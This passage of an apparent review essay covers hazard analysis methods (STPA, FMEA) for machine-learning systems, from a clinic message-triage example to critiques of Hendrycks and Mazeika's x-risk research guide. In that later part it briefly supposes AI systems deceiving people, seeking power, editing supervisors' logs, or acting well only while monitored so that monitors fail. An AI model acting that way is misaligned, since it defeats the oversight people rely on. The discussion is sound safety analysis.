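In a constructed example, patients send a clinic 300 messages a day through its website. A language model reads each message and puts the conversation in an urgent queue or a routine one. A nurse should read everything in the urgent queue within an hour, and reads the routine queue within two days. An outside company supplies the model, and the clinic's manager decides how many nurses work on messages.

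The analysis begins with losses, which the clinic's stakeholders have to choose. Suppose they pick two: a patient suffers harm that prompt care would have prevented, and private medical details reach someone who should not see them. For the first loss, the main hazard is that a patient with an urgent problem waits more than an hour before a clinician reads their message.

A beginner might instead write "the model mislabels a message". Leveson and Thomas would call that a cause of the hazard, and they warn that analysts who list causes this early tend to overlook others. Here they might overlook the nurse being off sick, which would keep the patient waiting just as long even if the model labeled the message correctly.

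The analyst inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint that a clinician must read every urgent message within an hour. In case this constraint fails, the analyst adds a second one that the clinic must notice any urgent message that has waited longer and contact the patient.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, with the most authority at the top. The manager sets the nurses' hours and decides whether to install new versions of the model. The nurse can open messages and call patients, and both the nurse and the model can move conversations between queues. As feedback, the nurse sees the two queues and the manager gets a weekly report of average waiting times.

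The drawing already shows that the nurse has no way to report the model's errors to the manager or the supplier. When she finds, two days late, that a message marked routine was urgent, she calls the patient, but the model will go on making the same mistake.

In the third step the analyst asks four questions about each control action, one for each of the ways in which Leveson says a command can be unsafe. They head the columns of the table below. The last question applies only to actions that continue over time, such as pressing a brake or keeping a conversation in a queue. Here are the answers for two of the clinic's control actions:

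| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps a conversation in the urgent queue | A patient describes signs of a stroke and the model leaves the conversation in the routine queue | The model adds so many minor complaints that the nurse can't read the queue within an hour | The model sorts messages in hourly batches, so a report of chest pain reaches the queue late | The model takes an urgent conversation out before the nurse has read it |
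| Manager assigns nurses to the urgent queue | Nobody covers the queue at lunchtime | The manager assigns a nurse who also has to see walk-in patients | A second nurse starts only after Monday's backlog has built up | The second nurse leaves while urgent messages are still waiting |

Each entry includes the circumstances that make the action unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe. They also tell analysts to assume the worst about everything else, so the clinic can't cross out an entry on the grounds that the nurse usually glances through the routine queue as well.

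The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. For example, a scenario might explain why the model removes an urgent conversation from the urgent queue too soon. At 9:00 a patient writes that her chest feels tight, and the model puts the conversation in the urgent queue. At 9:20, before the nurse has got to it, the patient writes again to ask for more hay fever tablets. The software files each conversation by its newest message, so this one moves to the routine queue, where the nurse has no reason to open it for two days.

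The model labelled both messages correctly, so a benchmark that tested it on single messages would show no errors. The analysis instead leads to a design requirement that only a nurse may move a conversation out of the urgent queue, and only after opening every unread message in it. Retraining the model would not meet this requirement, because the fault is in the filing rule.

The entry about minor complaints works similarly. Suppose ten of the day's 300 messages are truly urgent. The current model marks 40 messages urgent and catches nine of the ten. The supplier offers a new version that catches all ten but marks 120. A nurse who reads 12 messages an hour gets through 96 in an eight-hour day, so 24 of the 120 will wait until the next day, and one of those may be truly urgent. A benchmark would show that the new version catches more urgent messages, and it might count the extra false alarms,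 but it would not show that this clinic can handle only 96 marked messages a day.

A good nurse might have spotted both problems without a diagram, but the case for STPA is that its routine makes finding them depend less on having such a nurse present.

### Starting from the parts instead

The usual alternative is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, which engineers have used since the 1940s. An FMEA analyst lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail. The analyst then scores every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales: how severe its effect would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

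risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

In the clinic, the analyst might give "model labels an urgent message routine" 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which multiply to 252. A website outage might get 7, 3 and 1, which multiply to 21. The clinic would work on the model first. STPA provides no such number. Analysts can rank its results by how bad the associated loss is, but not by how likely that loss is.

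An analyst using FMEA could easily miss what went wrong with the message about hay fever tablets, because no part of the clinic failed. The model, the queue and the nurse all did what their instructions required. But the analyst would probably find the problem if they listed "keep urgent conversations in view until someone reads them" as a function of the queue.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on one product, a demonstration site that turns written descriptions into pictures. They held workshops with 15 professional artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated text-to-image models. They then analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters for unsuitable requests and images, and an artist's use of the site. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

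For the data stage, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For the stage that combined the model with filters, FMEA produced 14 and STPA produced 16. Both methods led the researchers to a problem they had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the model could fail to understand what artists from those groups ask for.

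STPA also turned up problems between teams. For example, ethical review staff might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late to be used. FMEA missed this problem because it started from the list of data filters, and the delay is not a fault in any of them.

The two analyses did cover different things, but the study can't show which method finds more. The lists were deliberately incomplete. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have carried over into the other. Rismani and colleagues offered the work as an illustration and noted that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

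### Where machine learning strains the method

The fullest attempt to adapt STPA is Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. They applied it to three systems:

- A linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies. It alerts a doctor, who makes the decision.
- A program under development in Canada that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and it acts without a person approving each dose.
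- Image generators that artists use to make storyboards for videos.

The system boundary was hard to draw from the start. Developers said they could see little of what a model had learnt and had little control over it, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model would contain little that anyone could change. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon instead drew boundaries around activities, such as collecting data, building the model and using it.

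The image generators were harder to analyse because people can use them for almost anything. "Use of the demo" was too vague for an analyst to say which hazards anyone could control. The researchers therefore narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one particular storyboard, where people control the prompt, the safety filters and the decision to publish. This is a sensible way to analyse a storyboard, but it replaces a general-purpose system with one of its uses, so the developer of such a system still faces the difficulty that Dobbe's programme had already met.

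Another difficulty was deciding who controls whom. The sepsis model officially only advises doctors, but if the hospital requires them to follow its alerts, the model in effect controls them. Similarly, the clinic's nurse can overrule the language model, but it determines what she reads first. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon advise analysts to treat these roles as dependent on circumstances. Who controls whom matters for deciding who is accountable, but perhaps less for finding hazards. According to the *STPA Handbook*, confusing a command with feedback seldom changes the results much, because the analyst will meet the same problem again when writing scenarios.

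The four questions about control actions needed little change, but the scenarios had to be extended to cover cases where a model's abilities change through retraining, an update or wider use, and the safeguards don't keep up. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon say that traditional STPA does not typically consider such cases. They overstate the novelty, since the changed catalyst at Moerdijk was a similar case. But a supplier can change a language model far more often than a chemical plant changes its catalyst, so the reminder is useful.

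PHASE, or Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, is a guideline based on these lessons. It directs analysts to consider social harms alongside injuries and poor performance. For the storyboards, the losses included loss of creativity and diversity. The STPA handbook already allowed analysts to count anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable as a loss, and its examples include lost reputation and leaked information. PHASE therefore mainly adds prompts rather than changing the rules, but engineers used to working on aircraft may well need them.

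The adaptation may have weakened the method in one respect. One of the hazards in the sepsis case is that the system produces a model or output that "does not meet performance requirements". Leveson and Thomas warn against writing hazards as departures from a specification, because the specification may be wrong. An analyst who starts from the sepsis hazard could miss a model that meets every requirement and still misleads a doctor. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon are aware of this danger, and describe a sepsis model that passes an accuracy audit but contributes to a death because a doctor trusts or misreads an imperfect alert.

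The evidence behind PHASE is also uneven. The lead author carried out all three analyses. For the sepsis model she relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper, while for the insulin program she met two researchers monthly for eight months. Students on a graduate course later tried the guideline, and their feedback helped improve it. This evidence does not show whether people using PHASE find more hazards than people using the original handbook.

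### What companies made of it

Before adapting STPA, Rismani had asked people in the industry whether they would want it. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies that summer, before ChatGPT appeared. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed each method for ten minutes.

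The practitioners liked the structure. Their existing work was often improvised, and people from different disciplines meant different things by "risk". Some valued that STPA starts from losses. FMEA seemed more familiar but gave them no systematic way to think about how people would interact with the system. Several asked how either method could work for a language model or image generator that had no single use.

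They were less hopeful about getting their employers to adopt it. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and the people who assessed risks often had no power to make those teams change anything. One researcher said it was very hard to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire system, which is what STPA's second step requires. A product manager said of both methods that "you would need to hire an entirely new type of person". Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

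Five minutes is too short to judge a method, so the praise for STPA is weak evidence. The complaints about incentives deserve more weight because the practitioners were describing their own jobs. However, only two of the 30 were engineers, and engineers would have to do much of the work.

OpenAI used a different kind of hazard analysis for Codex, its model for writing computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, included a short hazard analysis and cited Leveson on risk factors. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) presented the fuller procedure and compared it to a preliminary System Hazard Analysis, an older technique that, unlike STPA, combines a hazard's severity with its probability.

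They began by testing what Codex could do. Risk assessments normally assume that the analysts already know a system's abilities and limits, but nobody knew those of a new language model. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It did badly on programs whose parts had to run at the same time.

Khlaaf and colleagues then rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They gave a 2B to the hazard of Codex writing code that encodes bias against certain groups. Under their rules, a 2B rating meant the risk was unacceptable and that OpenAI should stop and fix it at once. They estimated that controls such as usage policies and blocked outputs would lower the rating to 2C, a level of risk that senior managers could accept or reject.

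They rated the danger of someone using Codex to help build a weapons system 1E (catastrophic but improbable) because the model could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. They warned that this risk might rise as the model improved, and coding agents now take on far larger jobs. Testing the model gave them a reason for the rating, which STPA does not provide, but the rating was valid only while the model remained that limited. STPA would have kept the hazard on the list however unlikely it seemed.

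The clearest account of how much work STPA takes at a software company comes from Google, which has used it to prevent failures in its own computing services. In a December 2024 article for USENIX, the computing association, Falzone and Treynor Sloss reported that analyzing one of Google's most complex systems takes some weeks of engineers' time. The analyses had found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to losses, and the company dealt with some quickly and others through its normal planning.

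Their main example is a program that reduces a service's reserved computing resources when the service seems not to need them all. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated a reduction, but less to the current usage figures it relied on. In 2021 the program received wrong figures for a critical service and scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice of the pending cut. The cut took effect and caused a major outage.

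STPA describes this failure well. The program did what its design required, its feedback was wrong, and the people who could have stopped it had no feedback at all. But Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say that anyone had analysed the program beforehand, so the example doesn't show that STPA would have prevented the outage. Their count of hundreds of scenarios is also hard to interpret, because they don't report how many were serious, how many the engineers already knew about, or what another few weeks of ordinary review would have found.

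Google evidently thought the results were worth the effort. Its page on STAMP, the theory behind STPA, lists conference talks on the method from 2025. The page also describes using a companion technique, CAST, to investigate past failures, including one in which Google Maps showed the wrong city names.

### Agents and automated analysts

Later work has turned to systems that act with less supervision. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour is learned rather than specified part by part by an engineer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system.

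Language models have also begun to perform STPA. They are appealing for this because STPA takes so much labour, but using them adds a new source of error to the safety process. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines that problem by applying STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The control structure includes the model, the checks on its output, a voting stage, the gate that releases a finished report, and the engineer on call.

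Most of the hazards found this way concern record-keeping and release. The tool might fail to log a call to the model, or send out a report while errors remain unresolved. The written principles that guide the model might change between runs. Someone might tamper with the description of the system under analysis to steer the result. Each hazard leads to a constraint that the tool's builders can enforce.

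These findings are practical, and a test of how well the model writes hazard analyses could easily miss several of them. The paper uses the handbook's four questions about control actions but presents the results as hazards that classical STPA never raises. That is true only in the sense that analysts normally apply STPA to an aircraft or an infusion pump, not to their own tools.

### Does STPA find more than other methods?

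Only a few claims that STPA is superior rest on a comparison. In Leveson's fertiliser plant example, a team using STPA found a valve problem that a HAZOP team had missed. Leveson and colleagues also compared STPA with a standard set of aerospace methods on the design of an aircraft's wheel brakes, and reported that STPA found hazards the standard process omitted, especially ones involving software and human operators. This result supports the theory, but Leveson was evaluating a method she had invented.

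Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a fairer test. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had them analyse the software in a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Every group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on a different system each time. The researchers pooled all the safety requirements that the students found and calculated the share that each method had contributed:

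| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

The differences in requirements found and in time taken were statistically significant. STPA users found about 36% more requirements than FMEA users but took about 23% longer, so they found roughly 10% more per minute of work.

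STPA users also found more types of requirement, although the researchers based their list of types partly on Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. The scores come from only three final group reports per method, and they give trivial and vital requirements equal weight. The experiment is still better evidence than a case study by an enthusiast. It supports the modest claim that beginners with a couple of hours will probably find more software requirements with STPA, but none of the three systems used machine learning.

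Of these machine learning studies, only the image-generator study used STPA and another method on the same system, and a single analyst led both analyses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that examining the sepsis model or its data alone would not reveal the danger of a doctor misusing an alert. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it by asking a separate team to look for hazards that way.

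Even a better experiment could not show that an analysis was complete. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner could measure each method only against the hazards the students had found between them, so a hazard that everyone missed would not count against any method. STPA's four questions cover the ways a given command can go wrong, so Falzone and Treynor Sloss are right in a narrow sense to call it comprehensive. But the questions cover only the commands in the diagram, and only in circumstances the analyst has imagined.

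The scenarios are the least structured part of the procedure. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, both to help new practitioners who may get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps. This should make omissions easier to see, but someone still has to decide what goes into the control structure.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions. They suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and comparing their lists. This would show how much the results vary, but it means doing the work several times. It would also not catch an omission that all the analysts shared. For example, if the clinic's receptionist answers some messages when the nurse is busy, and nobody thinks to mention it, the receptionist will be missing from every diagram.

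## Systemic factors: what the existential-risk agenda took

STPA needs a particular system to analyse. Researchers who study existential risk mostly worry about AI that nobody has built yet, so they can't draw its control structure or list its commands. They took a looser idea from system safety, Leveson's view that accidents grow out of systemic factors, meaning background conditions such as an organisation's culture, its budget and the pressure to beat competitors. Dan Hendrycks, whose textbook includes Leveson, Perrow and Taleb in its reading list, used this idea to argue about which research should count as AI safety.

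### Four areas of research

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided safety research in machine learning (ML) into four areas:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand attackers and rare events. For example, a self-driving car should know that a stop sign may not apply when a traffic officer is holding it upside down.
- Monitoring means detecting misuse, hidden functions and unexpected abilities, and knowing when to trust a model's output.
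- Alignment means giving models objectives that reflect human values, and getting them to pursue those objectives safely.
- Systemic safety deals with dangers in the setting where people use the model.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that this scope is wider than that of the 2016 list of accident problems, which concentrated on robustness and alignment. Leveson's part in the agenda was small. Hendrycks and his co-authors cited her book alongside an older report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

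Hendrycks and colleagues used "systemic safety" to mean using machine learning to improve the surroundings in which AI systems operate, which is different from Leveson's subject despite the similar name. Their two examples were software that detects intruders or repairs insecure code, and forecasting tools for political leaders. To explain the second, they pointed to nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil. They said that policy and governance work would also be integral to safety, but they were writing for engineers, so they discussed only what engineers could build.

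That is a substantial change from Leveson, who wants managers or regulators to act when she finds that a company has cut its maintenance staff. A forecasting tool might help those managers, but it doesn't oblige them to act. The agenda also adapted a Defense Department list of risks, dropping the category for personnel management to make room for risks from the ML system. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) later reused the four areas, and its discussion of systemic safety starts with software security.

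### The case for indirect work

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave the wider system a larger role in a series of posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They proposed that safety researchers use the ML community's existing ways of solving technical problems, avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and treat safety as a sociotechnical matter. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turned these ideas into a guide for researchers.

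Both were answering a demand that researchers often faced, which was to explain how their work would directly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Take anomaly detection, the study of software that flags inputs unlike anything a model met in training. It seems useful, but it is hard to say which disaster it would prevent, in which company, and by what sequence of events. Hendrycks and Mazeika called it simplistic to require such a story of everyone. Their reasoning was roughly this:

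1. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and some of these are remote or work through feedback loops.
2. Safety is therefore an emergent property of the whole sociotechnical system, as Leveson says.
3. Improving a background factor can make accidents less likely without fixing any particular failure.
4. So research can reduce existential risk by improving such a factor, even if nobody can trace a direct path from the research to a prevented catastrophe.

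They called these background causes diffuse factors. The first was safety culture, the attitudes of the people who build a system. They quoted Leveson, who called it "the most important to fix". Another was the cost of safety features, since a designer under pressure is more likely to include a cheap one. They also listed competition, the size and budget of safety teams, the judgement of leaders, regulation, and whether a field rewards people for safety work that doesn't advance capabilities. Anomaly detection could help with several of these. For example, a detector that raises fewer false alarms makes operators less likely to ignore the real ones.

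Hendrycks and Mazeika's guidance also includes habits from research on high-reliability organisations, such as studying near misses, rotating jobs and distrusting simple explanations. The habits may be good ones, but they come from a theory that conflicts with the rest of the guidance. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argued in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the conclusions of that research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and Leveson has since described it as representing the opposite of her approach. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an earlier article by Leveson, Dulac and others, with almost the same title, to support their point about indirect causes.

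The guide also reproduces a simplified version of Leveson's control structure, but only to illustrate how many factors affect safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't draw a control structure for an AI company or look for missing feedback. "Safety constraints" are central to Leveson's theory, but the guide mentions them only in a long list of possible contributing factors. The diagram also leaves out Leveson's separate hierarchy for development, where most of the guide's readers work.

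The argument was partly aimed at other safety researchers. An appendix criticises the strategy of designing an ideal AI that would be completely safe in theory. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that complex systems fail in ways nobody can predict by analysis, and that complex systems that work usually evolved from simpler ones. Researchers should therefore steadily improve real models and measure the results. This is a reasonable case for experiments, but Leveson draws a different lesson from complexity. She wants engineers to analyse hazards before they build, and much of that analysis is desk work.

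### Does it let everything in?

The first three steps of the argument are well supported. The budget cuts at Bhopal and the commercial pressure on Boeing contributed to accidents, and anyone who asked only which part broke would have missed them. The fourth step is weaker, because a background factor can matter a great deal even if a particular piece of research has no effect on it.

Suppose a researcher publishes a test of whether image classifiers can recognise rare birds. The test measures robustness, meaning how well models handle unusual cases. It also gives other researchers a score to improve, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count creating a metric as a contribution to safety culture. A ready-made test may also reduce the cost of a safety feature. The researcher can therefore claim three benefits from the list, though hardly anyone would think the test had made human extinction less likely.

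Accident investigators can check this sort of claim against evidence. Researchers trying to influence a future AI system have no such evidence, and with a long list of factors they can easily find one that fits.

Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research with only an indirect connection to its goal may drift away from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika told researchers to choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and rated 12 problems on all three. Adversarial robustness, for example, got the top mark for importance and the bottom one for neglectedness. But they define importance as the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, and estimating that requires some idea of how the problem could lead to catastrophe. This is a milder form of the question they had called simplistic, and they answer it with dot ratings that they describe as rough estimates.

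A weaker conclusion is still defensible, namely that the lack of a direct path is a poor reason to dismiss research if the researcher can say which factor it would change, who would act on it, and how anyone could tell. Work on the cost of safety features passes this test fairly well, because one can check whether companies adopt a safeguard as it gets cheaper. A claim to improve safety culture usually fails it without evidence that people in an AI company behaved differently afterwards.

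### The safety-capabilities balance

The guide asks researchers to show that a method improves safety more than ordinary AI progress would have, a condition that might keep out unhelpful work. Making a model generally more capable often improves its safety scores too, so a researcher can appear to advance safety while mostly advancing AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra capability a capabilities externality.

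To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that among existing image classifiers, each extra point of accuracy goes with one extra point on a test of anomaly detection. A standard model scores 75 for accuracy and 80 for detection. One new method raises these scores to 80 and 85, so detection improves only as much as the gain in accuracy predicts. Another method also raises detection to 85 but leaves accuracy at 75. Only the second method improves the balance. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that in real classifiers, detection does tend to rise with accuracy, but some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy.

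They applied the idea to research that many people regarded as safety work. Training language models on users' preferences can improve the models' general capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better at judging its own uncertainty, or more honest. Improving accuracy plainly advances capabilities, so they advised safety researchers to work on honesty and the judgment of uncertainty instead.

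Some researchers would object that they need more capable models to study the dangers of capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many neglected problems don't require more capable models, and that everyone else was already advancing capabilities. This answer is persuasive for an academic choosing a project, but less so for a problem such as deception, which a weak model may not be able to attempt.

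The condition only partly repairs the argument about diffuse factors. It rules out capabilities research labeled as safety research, but not the bird test, which passes easily because it barely affects general capabilities. Harmless but irrelevant research can satisfy both the list of factors and the balance, and it still uses up money and people.

The condition is also in tension with the theory behind it. The guide says that safety belongs to the whole sociotechnical system, then proposes to measure progress with two scores from a model. Kroll and colleagues classify such scores, including benchmarks for "safety" and "alignment", as properties of a component. If a better anomaly detector persuades a company to release a dangerous product six months early, neither score will reflect that. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the worry that safety work might create false confidence. They replied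 that many companies, such as Google Brain, had no credible safety effort at the time, and that the field should watch for this problem later. Their reply addressed the situation in 2022 but left the problem unmeasured.

### Risk as a product

Alongside the systems view, the guide offers a formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A chemical company can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, by building its plant far from a town, or by giving workers protective clothing. These reduce the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability respectively. A similar product had already appeared in a footnote to the 2021 agenda, with a wet floor as the example. The formula gives each of the four research areas a job:

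| Research area | What it reduces | On a wet floor | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | A young adult who slips is less likely to be hurt than an elderly one | A model withstands inputs that an attacker has designed to fool it |
| Monitoring | Exposure | People see a warning sign and walk around | A detector finds a hidden function before anyone relies on the model |
| Alignment | The hazard from the model itself | No example | A model is less inclined to deceive people or seek power |
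| Systemic safety | Hazards in the surroundings, along with exposure and vulnerability to them | A fan dries the floor faster | Better defences make cyberattacks less likely to succeed |

The guide uses "hazard" to mean any source of danger, the broad sense that Leveson rejects. Its speculative hazards include deception, power-seeking, the use of AI as a weapon, and "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so much work to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves. These worries are serious but hard to turn into safety constraints. "An AI agent can edit the logs that its supervisors rely on" is closer to a hazard in Leveson's sense than "deception" is, because it describes a state that an engineer could forbid and check for.

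The factors may also depend on one another, although multiplying them can suggest that each can be adjusted on its own. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only while inspectors were measuring them. If an AI system behaved the same way, its tendency to deceive (a hazard) would also defeat the monitoring meant to limit exposure. Halving both hazard and exposure in the formula cuts the risk to a quarter, but in practice the monitoring might achieve nothing.

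The best defence of the formula is that they never meant it as arithmetic. They call it notional and say the multiplication sign only indicates interaction. Read that way, it is a useful checklist, because a researcher who has thought only about making a model less dangerous can use it to see that limiting who is exposed to the model is also an option. Leveson's objections to calculating risk hardly apply to a checklist.

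But they don't keep to this reading. They extend the formula by dividing by people's ability to cope with an accident. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the ability to cope is zero, and they conclude that the equation shows the risk to be limitlessly great. A notional equation can't show that. And if the result is infinite, halving the hazard leaves it infinite, so the formula can no longer be used to tell whether any of the four research areas reduces the risk.

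### Nines of reliability

The guide also includes a scale for measuring how close a system is to never failing. If an event has a probability p of going well, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A 90% chance of success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. A 99.5% chance is about 2.3 nines. Each extra nine means failure is ten times less likely.

For most technology there is a point at which the remaining risk is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk has no such point, because a single failure is permanent, and so it is always worth adding another nine. They support this with a simple model in which the risk of catastrophe stays the same every year. The table works through what that model implies:

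| Chance of avoiding catastrophe in a year | Nines | Average time until catastrophe | Chance of getting through a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 years | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 100 years | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 years | 99% |

They say that adding nines does not suffer steeply diminishing returns. The third column supports this, since every nine multiplies humanity's expected lifetime by ten. In the last column, however, going from two nines to three raises the chance of surviving the century by more than 50 percentage points, while adding a fourth raises it by only about 9. Whether returns diminish therefore depends on how much one cares about people who will live thousands of years from now.

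*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with existential risk, puts the highest risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. That is four nines. NASA's limit for a crewed mission, 1 in 270, is about 2.4. But these figures concern the death of a worker or a crew. Counting nines measures how often something fails and leaves out how much is lost, so four nines against extinction would be a very different achievement from four nines in a refinery.

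The guide's use of the word "reliability" conflicts with Leveson's view that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but the conflict is partly verbal. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the scale, which he called "nines of safety". If success means that no catastrophe happens, the scale measures safety under a misleading name, but if it means that a component met its specification, Leveson's objection applies in full. The guide moves between these two meanings, presenting the scale as a model of reliability and then using it to discuss the survival of civilisation.

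Leveson's distrust of probability figures is a bigger problem. An engineer can estimate how often a type of valve sticks because there are thousands of valves to observe. Nobody has a comparable sample of advanced AI systems, and no one would be left to record a permanent catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika rightly don't invent a value for p. But machine-learning researchers get percentages from every benchmark, and the scale makes it tempting to use them. A monitor that catches 99.9% of attacks in a test has three nines on that test, but it may have far fewer against an attacker who looks for the cases it misses, or in a company where nobody reads the alerts.

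The permanence of extinction does justify the attitude behind the scale. Airlines and chemical companies have improved partly by investigating their accidents. People can't do this with extinction, so they have reason to keep reducing the risk after an ordinary engineer would stop. But having no past cases to study also makes the probability harder to know. This strengthens the case for methods such as Leveson's, which look for ways a system could become dangerous without needing to know how likely they are. The nines are a useful reminder that 99% is a terrible safety record for something that can happen only once, but nobody has a way to measure them yet.

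### The X-Risk Sheet

The guide ends with a practical tool, the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Its 15 questions, in shortened form, are:

1. How does the work aim to reduce existential risk?
2. Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failures does it affect directly?
3. Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly?
4. In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or otherwise do a lot of good?
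5. Are the results fragile, for instance because they rest on strong assumptions?
6. Is it implausible that any practical system could ever do this task much better than people?
7. Does the approach depend heavily on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability?
8. Does it trade off strongly against general capabilities or economic value?
9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities?
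10. How might it speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
11. Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
12. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness?
13. Does a person's general intelligence or education strongly predict skill at the task?
14. Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?
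15. What else should readers know?

Researchers answer seven of these questions in writing. For the other eight (5 to 8 and 11 to 14), they tick a box if the answer is yes, and a yes is a warning sign.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers, two of which they had helped to write. One of the other three is a 2018 paper on adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. An attacker can make an image classifier fail by slightly changing an image's pixels. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each training image, and the model learns to classify the altered image correctly.

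The sheet connects this to existential risk by analogy. A powerful AI system that pursues a flawed objective will look for the flaws, much as an attacker looks for weak points in a classifier. Training the objective to withstand attack might therefore stop the system from exploiting it. However, the sheet also says that the small changes studied in images may be irrelevant to objectives. Under indirect effects, it lists layered defence, the cost of safety features, better monitoring, and safety culture. It includes safety culture because the paper created a metric.

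Two boxes are ticked, one for question 6 and one for question 8, on trade-offs with capabilities and economic value. Adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary images and considerably more expensive to train. According to the closing remarks, this is why most real image classifiers don't use it. Many papers would be better for this candour, but it makes the claim about the cost of safety features look odd. Later research may bring the cost down, according to the sheet, but the method itself was expensive and few people wanted it.

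The sheet's weakness is that no answer counts as failing. Under its instructions, individual responses don't settle whether a paper is relevant, and nobody is assigned to check them. An author could treat the sheet as a formality, and someone with nothing to say about existential risk could still write a paragraph for question 3. In its favour, a written claim is easier to challenge than a vague remark to a funder, and authors are asked in question 10 to argue against themselves. A funder who read the answers critically could find the sheet valuable.

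Few researchers seem to have used the sheet. An arXiv search for its standard wording found no other paper containing one. The search is not a full count of uses, because it missed at least one paper, on forecasting world events, that included a sheet. That paper came from Hendrycks's own circle, and there is no sign of a sheet by researchers unconnected with him.

Later publications continued to use the concepts after the form was dropped. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites Leveson and Perrow alongside reports on Chernobyl and other disasters. Hendrycks's 2024 textbook has a chapter on safety engineering and recommends drawing lessons from aircraft and nuclear power plants. The chapter keeps most of the guide's arrangement, according to the contents list on *Join the AISES course*, the page for the course based on the book. It begins with the decomposition of risk and the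 nines of reliability, then covers principles of safe design, accident models based on component failure, systemic factors, and rare, extreme events. Leveson describes component-failure models in her book in order to replace them, whereas the course teaches them alongside hers.

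## Evaluation in context: the sociotechnical proposals

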